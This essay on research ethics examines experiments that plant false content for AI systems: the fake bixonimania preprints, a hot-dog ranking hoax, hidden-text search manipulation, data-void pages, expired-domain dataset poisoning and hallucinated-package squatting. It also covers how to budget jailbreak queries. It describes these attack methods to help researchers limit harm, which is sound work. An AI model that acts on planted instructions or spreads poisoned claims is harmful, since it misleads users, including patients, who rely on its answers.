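AI tools already give authors references to works that don't exist. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote six reviews on mental health topics and invented 35 of their 176 citations. An editor can catch an invented citation by looking it up. But a fake paper that a researcher has posted online will pass that check, because the link works and the title and authors match.

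A paper that cites the fake one gives search engines and crawlers another page to find, and that page is more convincing than the original.

### An eye disease that nobody has

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, found that few of her students knew where language models get their information. She invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she wanted to leave "breadcrumbs" throughout the system to show a condition growing from a loose mention into an established disease.

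In March 2024 she published two blog posts about it on Medium. Chatbots were repeating the claim by 13 April. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives examples from that month. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, but others responded to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

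At that point no papers on bixonimania existed, not even fake ones. The team later posted two preprints, which are papers put online before peer review. The server's record shows that the first, by the fictional Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), arrived on 15 April, passed the server's checks on 25 April and went online the next day. The earliest answers must therefore have drawn on the blog posts, almost certainly through live search, since a month is very little time to collect a page, train a model on it and release the model. Many retellings wrongly say that the fake papers fooled the chatbots from the start.

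The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes a program that supposedly diagnoses the disease from photographs with 92% accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 6 May and describes a trial in which fifty people sat under a blue lamp for up to twelve hours a day.

The team filled both papers with jokes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "lying loser". He is listed as working at a university that doesn't exist, with funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*. The first paper includes thanks to a colleague at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS *Enterprise*. The disease's name is also a clue that it is invented, because doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions.

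The clearest warning is in the first paper's results section, which states that "this entire paper is made up". The second paper has no such sentence. It calls its participants "made-up" three times, but it also claims ethics board approval and informed consent from all participants. Neither abstract, which is the part most readers see first, states that the work is fictional. A specialist might still have noticed errors in the abstracts. Both describe light of 500 to 700 nanometres as blue, though most of that range is green, yellow or red. The second also refers to skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

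On 27 November 2024 the journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in Mullana, India. The paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, said that research on the mechanism was under way, and cited the second preprint. The false claim suited the study's results, because blue light from screens could explain why patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time a day, against 3.1 hours for mild cases.

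Nobody has shown that an AI tool supplied the reference. An author who searched the web for blue light and eyelids could have found the same preprint. According to AI Central's *Bixonimania*, Osmanovic Thunström does suspect that authors who cite papers they haven't read get the references from AI tools.

The false claim was still spreading almost two years after the first blog post. Futurism reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania to the journal *Nature* as probably made up, but a few days later described it as real. *Cureus* retracted the Indian study on 30 March, after *Nature* contacted it. *Nature* published its article on 7 April, and several AI systems then began giving corrected answers.

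The preprint server withdrew the papers on 10 April. The second was posted under the names of Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), and its withdrawal notice gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason. The title and authors are still visible, with the word "Withdrawn" in front. This is more useful than an empty page, because a reader who follows an old citation can find out what was wrong with the paper.

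### Was it worth doing?

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that her team had consulted physicians, patients and anyone else who might help make the experiment as harmless as possible. The team could also point out that it chose a mild condition and that people with worse motives can plant false health claims the same way. Alex Ruani, a misinformation researcher at University College London who was not involved, called the project "a master class" in how misinformation works.

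Some evidence suggests that the risk to patients was low. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms to a chatbot, it suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions before bixonimania. According to the nursing site article *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist, so at least some people who got the wrong diagnosis also got sensible advice. No patient is known to have been harmed.

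But nobody could find out, since the conversations were private and the team could not follow up with the people who had them. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. The first preprint also claimed that doctors often mistake bixonimania for conjunctivitis, and that most patients recover after wearing blue-light glasses for two weeks. Someone with a real eye infection could have relied on the glasses and delayed treatment.

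The experiment also did harm that would not appear in a list of risks to patients. Staff at the preprint server approved papers that they later had to withdraw. The second preprint attributes invented articles about bixonimania to real journals, including the *Journal of Cosmetic Dermatology*. The journal that published Banchhor and colleagues' study retracted it. They deserve much of the blame for citing a paper they had evidently not read carefully, but their 250 patients had agreed to be examined for that study.

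Reuther (2026) asked in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers* whether the team should have left the preprints online. He wrote this on 9 April, the day before the server withdrew them.

Critics can make a strong case against the preprints from the dates alone. Osmanovic Thunström recalls noticing "immediately" that AI systems had picked up the blogs. If she knew this by 13 April, she had her answer about live search two days before she submitted the first preprint. She could have deleted the blog posts, told the companies and published the result. In that case, the preprints needed a separate justification, because they put the false claim in a place that doctors and scientists consult.

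The bixonimania experiment was also meant to test whether scientific-looking papers would get into the models themselves. The researcher expected some kind of filter to stop them. The question is worth answering, but training takes so long that a test has to run for months. While the papers were online, a chatbot could find them by searching, so a correct description of bixonimania didn't show that the model had learned about it in training. Taking the papers down after the crawlers had copied them would have made a better test. If a chatbot with its search turned off could still describe the disease months later, training would be the likely explanation, provided nobody else had written about it in the meantime.

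Earlier removal might also have prevented the citation in *Cureus*. Banchhor and colleagues finished collecting data in July 2024 and published in November. If the preprint had carried a withdrawal notice by June, any author, reviewer or editor who opened the link would have seen it, though an author could still have cited the preprint without opening the link.

The citation turned out to be the most striking result, and early removal would probably have prevented it. But it can't have been the reason for accepting the risk, because nobody expected it. Osmanovic Thunström thought that human readers would catch the jokes. Once the team learned of the citation, whenever that was, they should have told the journal promptly. According to AI Central, the correction began with *Nature*'s enquiry sixteen months after publication.

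By 2026, deleting the papers could do little about the copies. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, had saved the first preprint in January, and both papers carried a licence that allows anyone to download and redistribute them.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, ran a similar test with a much sillier claim. Lily Ray, a search specialist, had told him that people could change the answers AI tools gave by publishing a single article on their own websites. Germain published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal site. He ranked himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. The others on the list were invented people and real reporters who had let him use their names.

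Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He had considered claiming to be the best technology reporter, but thought that might be unethical. He then exposed the hoax in a BBC article. By 25 February, a reader of Schneier's blog had asked the chatbot Grok about the contest and got an answer describing his page as deliberately fake.

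His BBC article may also have reinforced the false claim. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at *Business Insider*, tried to take the title from him by publishing her own false ranking, but the AI tool she tried still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks the main reason is that his claim now appeared on several websites, including the BBC's, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. A researcher who exposes a hoax has to repeat the false claim, and some AI systems may count the repetition as support.

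Germain had also published an article about traffic police who were good with hula hoops. During his interview with Scientific American, the host searched for them, and Google's AI summary described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland and an Officer Maria Rodriguez of Miami. Germain had made up both officers, but the cities are real and the names are common, so an AI system could attribute the hula hooping to a real officer with the same name. Using an invented name that matches a real person's is as risky as naming that person without permission.

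### Which differences matter

Most people would find Germain's test easier to defend than Osmanovic Thunström's, most obviously because it was about hot dogs rather than illness. The subject matters because it affects what people do with a false answer. Overestimating how many hot dogs a journalist can eat does a reader no harm, but someone who misunderstands an eye infection may delay treatment.

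But the likely readers matter at least as much. Hardly anyone wants to know which technology journalist can eat the most hot dogs, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes search interest in the topic as a flat line. Germain's false answer therefore appeared mostly to people who had gone looking for it. The bixonimania experiment differed because chatbots mentioned bixonimania to people who described sore eyes and had never heard of it. A researcher can check for this beforehand by listing the questions the planted content would seem to answer and finding out whether the public asks them.

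Where a claim is published affects how much weight people and AI systems give it. A claim on a personal website has only the owner's reputation behind it, but one on a preprint server borrows the standing of science in general, much as an expired domain keeps its previous owner's reputation. AI systems seem to respond to such borrowed authority. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues tested 20 language models with 3.4 million prompts, using hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 doctor-approved scenarios. The models' safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from invented ones when the wording was clinical.

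Omar and colleagues gave the false claims directly to the models, so they didn't need to publish anything that patients or other authors might find. Germain had used a claim unlikely to hurt anyone to show that content from a new page can appear in AI systems' public answers within a day. Together, the two studies cover most of what the bixonimania experiment was meant to find out about AI systems. They don't show how a false claim gets into the scientific literature, and they appeared two years after the first blog post, so the researcher behind the experiment couldn't have relied on them. A team planning the same experiment today could rely on them, so it would have a harder time showing that the experiment was necessary.

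Germain also deserves credit for revealing his hoax within weeks, which gave the false claim little time to spread unchallenged. Bixonimania went without a prominent public correction for about two years, while AI developers were collecting data and at least one group of doctors was writing a paper. Disclosure limits how many people act on a false answer, but it can't excuse a dangerous test, because some people will act before they see the correction.

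### Does an obvious disclaimer make false content safe?

Defenders of the bixonimania preprints tend to argue that the jokes in them would have shown any reader at once that the disease was fake, so anyone who believed in it has only themselves to blame. This is a reasonable criticism of Banchhor and colleagues, who had a professional duty to read what they cited. It is not a reasonable criticism of a patient who asked a chatbot about sore eyes, because the patient never saw the preprints and had no duty to look for them.

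A link in the chatbot's answer helps little because, as Germain points out, people click on links far less often than they used to. Someone who reads only the abstract of either preprint, or only its title in a list of references, won't see a plain warning.

Jokes also make poor disclaimers because many true things sound absurd. Two Cambridge researchers tested this informally at a public event, which they describe in Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*. Four speakers presented their work, and the audience voted on who was lying. The two honest speakers received the most votes. One was an astrophysicist who works in galactic archaeology, the study of how the Milky Way formed, and an audience member thought the name was "too cool" to be real. A single event doesn't prove much, but it suggests that people are bad at guessing which strange details are signs of a fake. The jokes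 in the preprints are even harder to recognize because a reader has to know references such as Sideshow Bob.

Authors were ignoring obvious satire before chatbots could have been the cause. A 2015 April Fools' paper described "tin man syndrome", or ectopia cordis interna. Other authors later presented the condition as real in a case report about a young man. The journal retracted the report in 2025 after Retraction Watch (2025) covered the story, stating in its notice that the authors couldn't provide the necessary documentation.

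Clues were also an unreliable safeguard because the experiment was testing whether AI systems would detect that the papers were fake. The clues would protect the public only if the systems did, so any flaw the experiment found would mean that the public had been exposed to the fake material. Osmanovic Thunström seems to have expected the systems to detect the fakes, but the team also needed a plan in case they didn't, such as a date for taking everything down.

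A better disclaimer would have stated in the title and the first line of the abstract that the disease was invented for a test. This would have made the paper much safer for human readers. It would also have made the experiment a stronger test of the chatbots, because repeating a claim that a paper's title labels as false is a worse failure than missing a remark in the results section. However, the chatbots might have detected the label, and the experiment might then have produced no result for *Nature* to report.

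Even the coverage that exposed the disease has spread errors. In May 2026, a popular social media thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. AI Central traced the number to OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about any health topic in a day.

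## Controlled test domains and harmless payloads

The bixonimania preprints were on a server that doctors search, and anyone could find Germain's hot-dog ranking through Google. Researchers can greatly reduce a live test's reach by using a controlled test domain, which is a website they own, use only for the experiment, and keep out of results for ordinary users' queries. They can also use a harmless payload, which is test content that shows an attack would work without doing the damage of a real one. This limits the harm to anyone who still comes across the content. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) and *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) use simulated search, which makes both precautions unnecessary but can't test a particular live product from end to end.

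### Fifty dummy pages

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) provides an early model for this kind of test. The researchers studied whether a seller could get an AI search engine to recommend a product over its rivals by adding hidden text to the product's page. They tested Bing Copilot and Perplexity, which were both in public use at the time. They put 50 dummy pages about invented cameras, books and news on their own domain, and some of these pages contained instructions to the AI system that human visitors couldn't read.

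The pages ranked too low to appear for an ordinary question about cameras, so the researchers told the search engine to look for products on their domain. Pushing the pages up the rankings would have made them appear in other people's searches too. The researchers wrote that their approach avoided "polluting real search queries" and made it easier to compare results with and without an attack. For example, they could set up four competing products and vary how many of them used hidden text. Each seller gained by attacking, but all of them lost out when everyone did it. Researchers could not run that experiment on the open web because they would not control the rivals' pages.

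In one test, Bing had to choose between an invented camera and real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without hidden text and 59.4% of the time with it, slightly above the 57.9% rate for the real cameras.

Nestaas and colleagues admit that their method may have biased the results, since few people shopping for a camera tell the search engine which website to use. The 59.4% success rate applies only once the search engine has found the page, so an ordinary shopper's chance of getting the false recommendation also depends on whether the page ranks high enough. To check for this bias, the researchers tried more general queries that didn't name the domain, and the attack still worked. That makes the result more convincing, but it also suggests that strangers could have reached the pages.

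### What makes a domain controlled

Owning the domain lets researchers edit or delete a page at once, without asking a moderator, and put up a notice saying what it is for. It also confines some kinds of damage to the researchers' own sites. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of how AI search agents collect web pages, deliberately gave the agents errors, dropped connections and links that led in circles. The agents kept retrying, but all the extra traffic went to two sites the researchers ran.

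A drawback of testing on a researcher-owned site is that AI search tools may ignore it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that four English-web tools picked up an invented concept within a week. The researchers also posted articles about little-known travel destinations on their own WordPress site. After 40 posts, none of the ten AI search tools in the study had cited the site within a week. Matching articles on platforms that the tools already tended to cite appeared after a single post.

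Invented names keep the test away from people who are looking for something real. They also let researchers trace an answer to its source, because a name that appeared nowhere before the test must have come from the test page. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), a study of brand bias in AI search, checked that nobody had registered a web domain matching its invented brands. This check is sensible for brands, but it would miss a small shop without a website. It also wouldn't have helped with Germain's hula-hooping police officers, since most people don't own a domain in their own name.

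Results for an invented name can also make an attack look easier than it usually is. Once a tool had first cited Liu and colleagues' posts on a topic, it cited them in 62.9% of later answers for their invented concept and 18.8% for a technology debate that many other people had written about. The two topics also differed in other ways, so the researchers don't attribute the whole gap to competition from other pages. Even so, a team that tests only invented names shouldn't claim that an attacker could do equally well on a subject that is already well covered.

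Researchers also have to decide how visible to make their pages to search engines. They can submit individual pages to a search engine or leave crawlers to find them. They can also add a robots.txt file, which marks all or part of a site as off limits to crawlers. Its rules can allow search crawlers but exclude those that collect training data. Compliance is voluntary, however, and some crawlers ignore the file.

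Making pages less visible can leave a study with nothing to measure. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published 56 false pages and then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Twenty pages were on a website more than six years old that search engines already visited, 21 were on new sites that the team submitted by hand, and 15 were on new sites that the team left for crawlers to find. Content from the false pages, or a link to them, appeared in 31% of all answers and in 42.3% of answers about the first two groups, which implies that the 15 pages left to crawlers hardly ever appeared. Submitting pages by hand therefore gave them close to the least visibility that the study needed, though the team could have used fewer pages on the older site.

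A website's logs normally record its visitors' internet addresses, which count as personal data under some privacy laws. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, each AI company received web addresses containing a tag, so the researchers could recognise its requests without identifying anyone. The sites were public, so the logs also recorded unrelated visitors, but the researchers analysed only tagged requests. This protects the other visitors' privacy, but the team doesn't know how many outsiders came across the test. A daily count of untagged visits, without internet addresses, would be a reasonable compromise, though it would still miss people who read an AI answer based on the page and never visited the site.

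Removing the test pages at the end of a study prevents new copies, but takes effect slowly. Liu and colleagues deleted their 27 main test articles after eleven days and kept asking the same questions for four more days. On the last day, the Chinese AI tool Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept, and several other tools occasionally cited deleted posts. Removal also makes it harder for other researchers to check the work, so replacing the pages with a short notice, like the one on the withdrawn bixonimania preprints, is better than leaving an error message.

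### Estimating exposure

Before publishing a test page, researchers can estimate how many times strangers will see its content:

exposures = matching searches per day × chance that an answer uses the page × days online

Suppose people ask an AI search engine about bin charges in a real district 1,000 times a day, each answer has a 2% chance of using the planted page, and the page stays up for 14 days. The expected number of exposures is 1,000 × 0.02 × 14 = 280. If the page falsely says that collection is free, and one reader in twenty believes it and doesn't pay the £52 charge, the test has misled 14 households. If the page only makes the search engine add a meaningless word to its answer, 280 people see an odd word.

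Suppose the test page describes a district that doesn't exist. Perhaps one person a week searches for the name by accident, and the search engine will certainly use the test page because no other page covers the district. Two people would then be exposed to it in a fortnight. The invented name reduces exposure only because almost nobody searches for it. The few who do are more likely to see the test page than someone asking about a real district.

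Researchers can easily undercount matching searches. For bixonimania, an estimate based on the name alone would have been near zero and would have left out everyone who asked about sore eyes.

The 2% is also probably a guess. Researchers could improve it by first publishing a truthful page, asking the search engine the relevant questions, and measuring how often it uses that page. If the rate is 20%, the estimate for the real district rises to 2,800, and the researchers learn this before misleading anyone.

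The number of days should include the time that AI tools keep using the page after it is deleted. If that lasts four days, as it did for some of Liu and colleagues' content, then 280 exposures become 360. This total still excludes people who hear the claim from a friend and models that later train on a copy. The estimate is most useful for comparing designs, since a change that cuts it from hundreds to two is worth making even if every number is rough.

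### False pages that answer ordinary questions

Guerra and colleagues studied data voids, subjects on which the web has little or no reliable information, to find out whether an attacker could fill one with a single page. They questioned the AI tools without mentioning their websites, using questions that someone might ask after hearing a rumour, such as why so many small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red. This is more realistic than naming the website, but it means that a stranger who asked the same question would have got the same false answer.

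The team tried to make that unlikely and, if it happened, harmless. Two researchers drafted 90 false claims, and the others voted on each one. After three hour-long meetings, the team kept 56. They rejected a made-up medical regimen because it could have hurt someone, and a claim that an invented aircraft outperformed its competitors because it might have appeared in searches about real aircraft. They tried to ensure that no invented person or organisation shared a name with a real one. They asked ChatGPT not to train on their conversations, but left their pages open to AI companies' crawlers. They took the websites down afterwards and released the page texts as research data with the paper.

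Some of the claims the researchers kept seem to conflict with their own rules. They had decided to avoid drug recommendations, but one page described an invented company releasing a drug that reversed ageing. Another described a hair tool that supposedly cured headaches, and the AI tools cited it in eight of nine answers. They had also ruled out conspiracy theories that overlapped with existing ones, but they kept a claim that governments were using 5G towers to move people to the countryside. A page about an AI summit in New Delhi presented green jackets as coordinated political branding, and all nine answers cited it. An attendee who had noticed a few green jackets could have formed a false belief about real people. The chance of serious harm was small in each case, but several people had checked the claims for problems and these still got through, which suggests that a team shouldn't rely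 on screening alone.

Liu and colleagues chose safer subjects but had less control over the sites where they published. They excluded health, money, politics, public safety and anything aimed at vulnerable people. Because they were studying whether AI tools cite platforms where anyone can post, they had to use sites run by others, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. To test whether volume mattered, they posted 53 articles on one Chinese site, Sohu. They logged every post, deleted what they could within four weeks of the end of each phase, added disclaimers to posts they could still edit, and questioned all ten AI tools again afterwards.

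The researchers lost control of one test completely. For $14, they hired a company that promises to get its clients mentioned in AI answers, and asked it to promote an invented scientific imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the company had published 13 posts on five platforms, and within an hour Doubao had cited one. The posts were on accounts belonging to the company or its partners, so the researchers could only ask for them to be removed. They then checked and recorded which posts were still online.

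The purchase showed that this service exists and can work, which no test domain could have shown. But one order can't show how often it works, and the researchers placed it without a sure way to end the experiment. They could have made deletion after a day a condition of the order. The topic was fairly safe because few people would search for it. Still, the claim sounded scientific and included made-up measurements, and the bixonimania citation shows that such claims can reach the literature.

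Guerra and colleagues could remove every page themselves, while Liu and colleagues set stricter limits on what a page could say. A new study could use both safeguards by publishing only low-stakes claims on sites the researchers own, unless it specifically examines other people's platforms.

### Buying a domain that others still trust

Some large image datasets for training AI models are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Maintainers publish lists because storing that many pictures is expensive and raises privacy and copyright problems. But domains expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found addresses on expired domains in all ten of the datasets they first examined. For $60, an attacker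 could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million.

This would matter only if people were still downloading the pictures. To find out, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged requests to them for a year, starting in August 2022. They received about 15 million requests a month. Many came from crawlers unrelated to the datasets, but the researchers identified more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

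The researchers now owned the domains, but they could not keep outsiders away, so these were not controlled test domains in the sense used here. Other people's software was already set to contact the domains, just as infected computers were already set to contact the ones that the Torpig team registered. Buying a domain gives the new owner the right to decide how it responds, but the people whose software contacts it haven't agreed to deal with the new owner and usually don't know that the domain has changed ownership.

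Carlini and colleagues responded to every request for a picture on the expired domains they bought with a 404 error. The pictures had already been unavailable while the domains were expired, so the purchases left people downloading the datasets no worse off. On each domain's main page, they posted a notice explaining that it was part of a research study, with a contact address and an offer to return the domain if its owner had let it expire by accident, but nobody wrote to them. They also added a robots.txt file to deter ordinary crawlers, and limited how fast they looked up domains while searching for expired ones. Their IRB classed the study as exempt.

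Their logs stored a hash of each visitor's internet address instead of the address itself. A hash is a code computed from the original, and the same address always produces the same code. This protection is weak because there are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common type, and a computer can hash each one and look for a match. Mixing a secret value into the calculation and deleting that value after the study would prevent this.

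To measure how much damage poisoned images could do, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, only 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. When they tried to make the model mislabel a chosen image, they succeeded 60% of the time. They used the live domains only to show that people would have fetched whatever the domains offered.

Buying a domain legally does not by itself entitle a researcher to experiment with it. The experiment was acceptable here because the researchers recorded little about the visitors and sent them nothing new. If they had put even a harmless test picture at the old addresses, hundreds of strangers could have unknowingly trained models on it. Setting up email on an expired domain would have been worse, because the researchers could have received private messages meant for the former owner.

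The same paper covers Wikipedia, which anyone can edit without buying anything. Many training datasets use Wikipedia's periodic snapshots, so a bad edit made just before a snapshot can survive in the data even if a volunteer soon corrects the live article. To estimate the danger, Carlini and colleagues needed to know how quickly volunteers undo bad edits. They acknowledged that making some bad edits and timing the response would be the most accurate method, but they believed this "would be unethical".

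Instead, they studied 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history and looked for comments that editors commonly leave when they undo a change. From this they estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into the snapshot for at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, if nothing else stopped them. This was less accurate than vandalising Wikipedia to test the attack, but the researchers didn't need more precision. Earlier attacks had needed to poison only about 0.01% of a dataset, so even a large error wouldn't have changed the conclusion. Having permission to edit a public site, like owning a domain, doesn't settle whether an experiment there is fair to the people who rely on it.

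### Harmless content and isolated networks

Some payloads are harmless in themselves, such as an instruction to add a meaningless word. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) describes how one app inside ChatGPT can interfere with a user's interactions with another. The researchers demonstrated this by redirecting a hotel search, whereas an attacker could have tried to steal data. They also kept their malicious apps within their own accounts and never published them in the app store.

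The drawback of a harmless payload is that a system may accept a trivial instruction but refuse a dangerous one. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between a payload that secretly sent the user's conversation to an outside server and one that gave an outsider control of the computer. With one OpenAI model running the assistant, the first worked in all ten trials and the second in only four, because the model inspected the code and sometimes refused to run it. A test that used a meaningless word as its payload would have missed those refusals. A harmless payload can therefore show that an attacker's instructions reached the model and that it followed one, but researchers should be careful about claiming that it would follow a harmful one.

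When a study needs to test dangerous behaviour, researchers can make the payload harmless by confining it to an isolated test network, a group of machines that the team owns and has cut off from everyone else's. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested how consistent AI models were by having them attack a computer system 400 times. The researchers set up their own target in a rented section of Microsoft's cloud and used network rules to separate it from systems in real use. The models could break in and extract data without affecting anybody, because the data and the machine existed only for the experiment.

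The target had weak passwords and other well-known flaws, so the study is better evidence of how consistently models exploit easy openings than of how they would do against a well-defended company. Isolating the test network is also harder when the attacker is a commercial AI model, because the model runs on its provider's servers and the network needs at least one outside connection to reach it. Researchers should block all other outgoing traffic, since an agent that makes no progress against its target might try another machine.

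### Harmless copies for strangers

Spira and colleagues used both kinds of protection. They studied what happens when a user asks an AI assistant to download something by name and the assistant guesses the address. For software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the assistant often invented an owner. An attacker could register that name and wait for downloads. The researchers call this HalluSquatting, from "hallucination" and the old trick of registering web addresses that people mistype. They found the same problem on ClawHub, a marketplace for AI assistant add-ons called skills. In 140 requests for 14 skills, the assistant chose an unregistered name 127 times.

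The researchers could count an assistant's wrong guesses without registering anything, but to show that it would go on to download something from the wrong address, they wanted something to be there. After their ethics board approved the plan, they registered the wrong names and put working copies of the original software there, so that an outsider whose assistant made the same mistake would still get the functions they had asked for. Once the assistant had downloaded a copy onto the researchers' own test machine, they replaced parts of the copy with hostile code and watched what the assistant did. They made the GitHub copy private when they weren't using it, and removed all the public copies at the end.

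Under this design, GitHub and ClawHub never received hostile code, so the study could not test whether they would have detected it. Spira and colleagues admit this and cite other research showing that attackers can evade such detection.

The paper is somewhat inconsistent about the GitHub test. Its ethics and limitations sections describe a benign public copy, but its account of the attack says the team "briefly populated" the registered repository with attack content. The difference matters because one payload searched the computer for files containing access keys and sent them to the researchers' server. On the test machine, it found fake keys the researchers had planted. If the hostile version was public, even for a few minutes, it could have taken real keys from anyone who ran it.

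A controlled test domain normally uses names that nobody looks for, but these names were useful to the researchers because other people's assistants would look for them. One of the skills had 212,000 installations, and in 38 of 40 trials the assistant chose the same wrong name for it. If just ten people a day asked an assistant for that skill and the copy stayed up for a week, about 66 of the 70 would get the researchers' copy at the same error rate. The payload in such a test has to be harmless because strangers are likely to receive it.

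A defender of the study could say that those strangers weren't wronged, because they got exactly the functions they wanted. Without the researchers' copy, they might have got an error message or, if an attacker had registered the name first, something much worse. While the researchers held the name, nobody else could use it.

But the strangers had asked for software from one developer and got it from another without being told. A copy doesn't automatically receive the original developer's corrections, and removing a skill from ClawHub doesn't remove it from the computers where it's installed. Until the researchers took a copy down, its users depended on the researchers' honesty and the security of their account. The original developers also had reason to object, because they couldn't update the copies that some of their users were running.

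*Outer Limits* (2026) describes a similar limit to containment. Its browser tool shows participants researcher-written posts inside Reddit's real interface and stops their votes and comments from reaching Reddit. This protects other Reddit users, but participants wrongly believe that their votes count, which the paper acknowledges is deception. The strangers affected by the HalluSquatting study had stronger grounds for complaint because they hadn't joined a study.

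The wrong was small, and a strong enough need could justify it, but the researchers may not have needed public copies of everything. They might have been able to set up the test machine to send requests for the wrong GitHub address to a local copy that strangers couldn't reach. This would have been harder for skills, because the assistant also relies on ClawHub's search and installation system.

Even where a public copy was necessary, it could have included a notice saying that it was a research copy and linking to the original. Strangers who installed it would then have had a chance to find out what it was and replace it. The notice couldn't have affected whether an assistant chose the wrong address, because the assistant makes that choice before reading the files. The researchers were already editing the files on their own machine before the second stage, so they could have deleted the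 notice there.

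## How many attacks to run, and what counts as misuse of API access

A test that no stranger ever sees can still be too large. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot through its API puts nothing on the web, but every attempt adds to the load on the provider's servers and staff, and every success gives the researcher text that the provider had tried to prevent. Choosing the query budget, the number of requests a study will make, is therefore an ethical decision as well as a statistical one, and researchers should set it in advance based on the question they want to answer.

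### What more attempts cost

An API study can cost little and still send millions of requests. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested whether outsiders could work out hidden details of commercial models through their APIs. This took up to 2 million queries, costing $1, for one small OpenAI model, and up to 40 million, costing $200, for a larger one. OpenAI had agreed to these tests. A researcher who hasn't asked, and who budgets only in dollars, could send a provider an enormous number of requests without noticing.

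The provider is paid for the queries, but not for the time its security staff spend working out whether a burst of jailbreaks comes from a criminal or a doctoral student. Meanwhile, they may miss a real attack.

For *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Galip Erdem had four AI models attack his own server 100 times each. In March 2026, 91 of his 1,135 calls to Anthropic failed because its servers were overloaded, which cut short 39 of the 100 runs with its model Claude. Other developers reported the same errors at the time, so his study probably didn't cause them. But a program that immediately retries after such an error adds to the queue for paying customers. Researchers can avoid this by making their software wait longer after each failure.

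Running more attacks also carries a risk that is harder to measure, which is that the researcher starts exploiting a weakness instead of studying it. The first successful jailbreaks measure the weakness. After that, it is tempting to continue just to see what else the model will say or to get a more striking example for the paper. A researcher who hasn't written down beforehand how many attacks to run may not notice when his purpose has changed.

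### Working out a query budget

Suppose a researcher wants to know a jailbreak's success rate, *p*. He makes *n* independent attempts and counts the successes. His estimate will be off by some amount because of chance, and 95% of the time the error will be smaller than about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If he can accept an error of *e*, he sets the two equal and solves for *n*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*² ≈ 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

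He doesn't know *p* yet, but *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 0.5, so using 0.5 gives him enough attempts whatever *p* turns out to be. He needs 96 attempts for an error of ten percentage points either way and 384 for five points, because halving the error takes four times as many attempts. Before running the extra attempts, he should ask whether anybody would act differently on learning that the rate was 52% rather than 45%.

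A researcher often needs far fewer attempts, because even a short run of all successes or all failures is informative. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that ten attempts all succeed is *p*¹⁰. This is 5% when *p* is 0.74, so ten successes in a row are good evidence that the rate is above 74%. Similarly, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

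| Result | Attempts | What it supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeds | 10 | The rate is above 74% |
| Some succeed and some fail | 96 | The rate, to within 10 points |
| Some succeed and some fail | 384 | The rate, to within 5 points |
| No attempt succeeds | 100 | The rate is below about 3% |
| No attempt succeeds | 300 | The rate is below about 1% |

The researcher with the bin page could use this to test in two stages. He first asks the search engine about the bins ten times. If the meaningless word appears in every answer, he stops, because a rate above 74% is bad enough to report. If it doesn't, he continues to 96 queries. Looking at the results twice raises his overall chance of error slightly above 5%, which hardly matters here.

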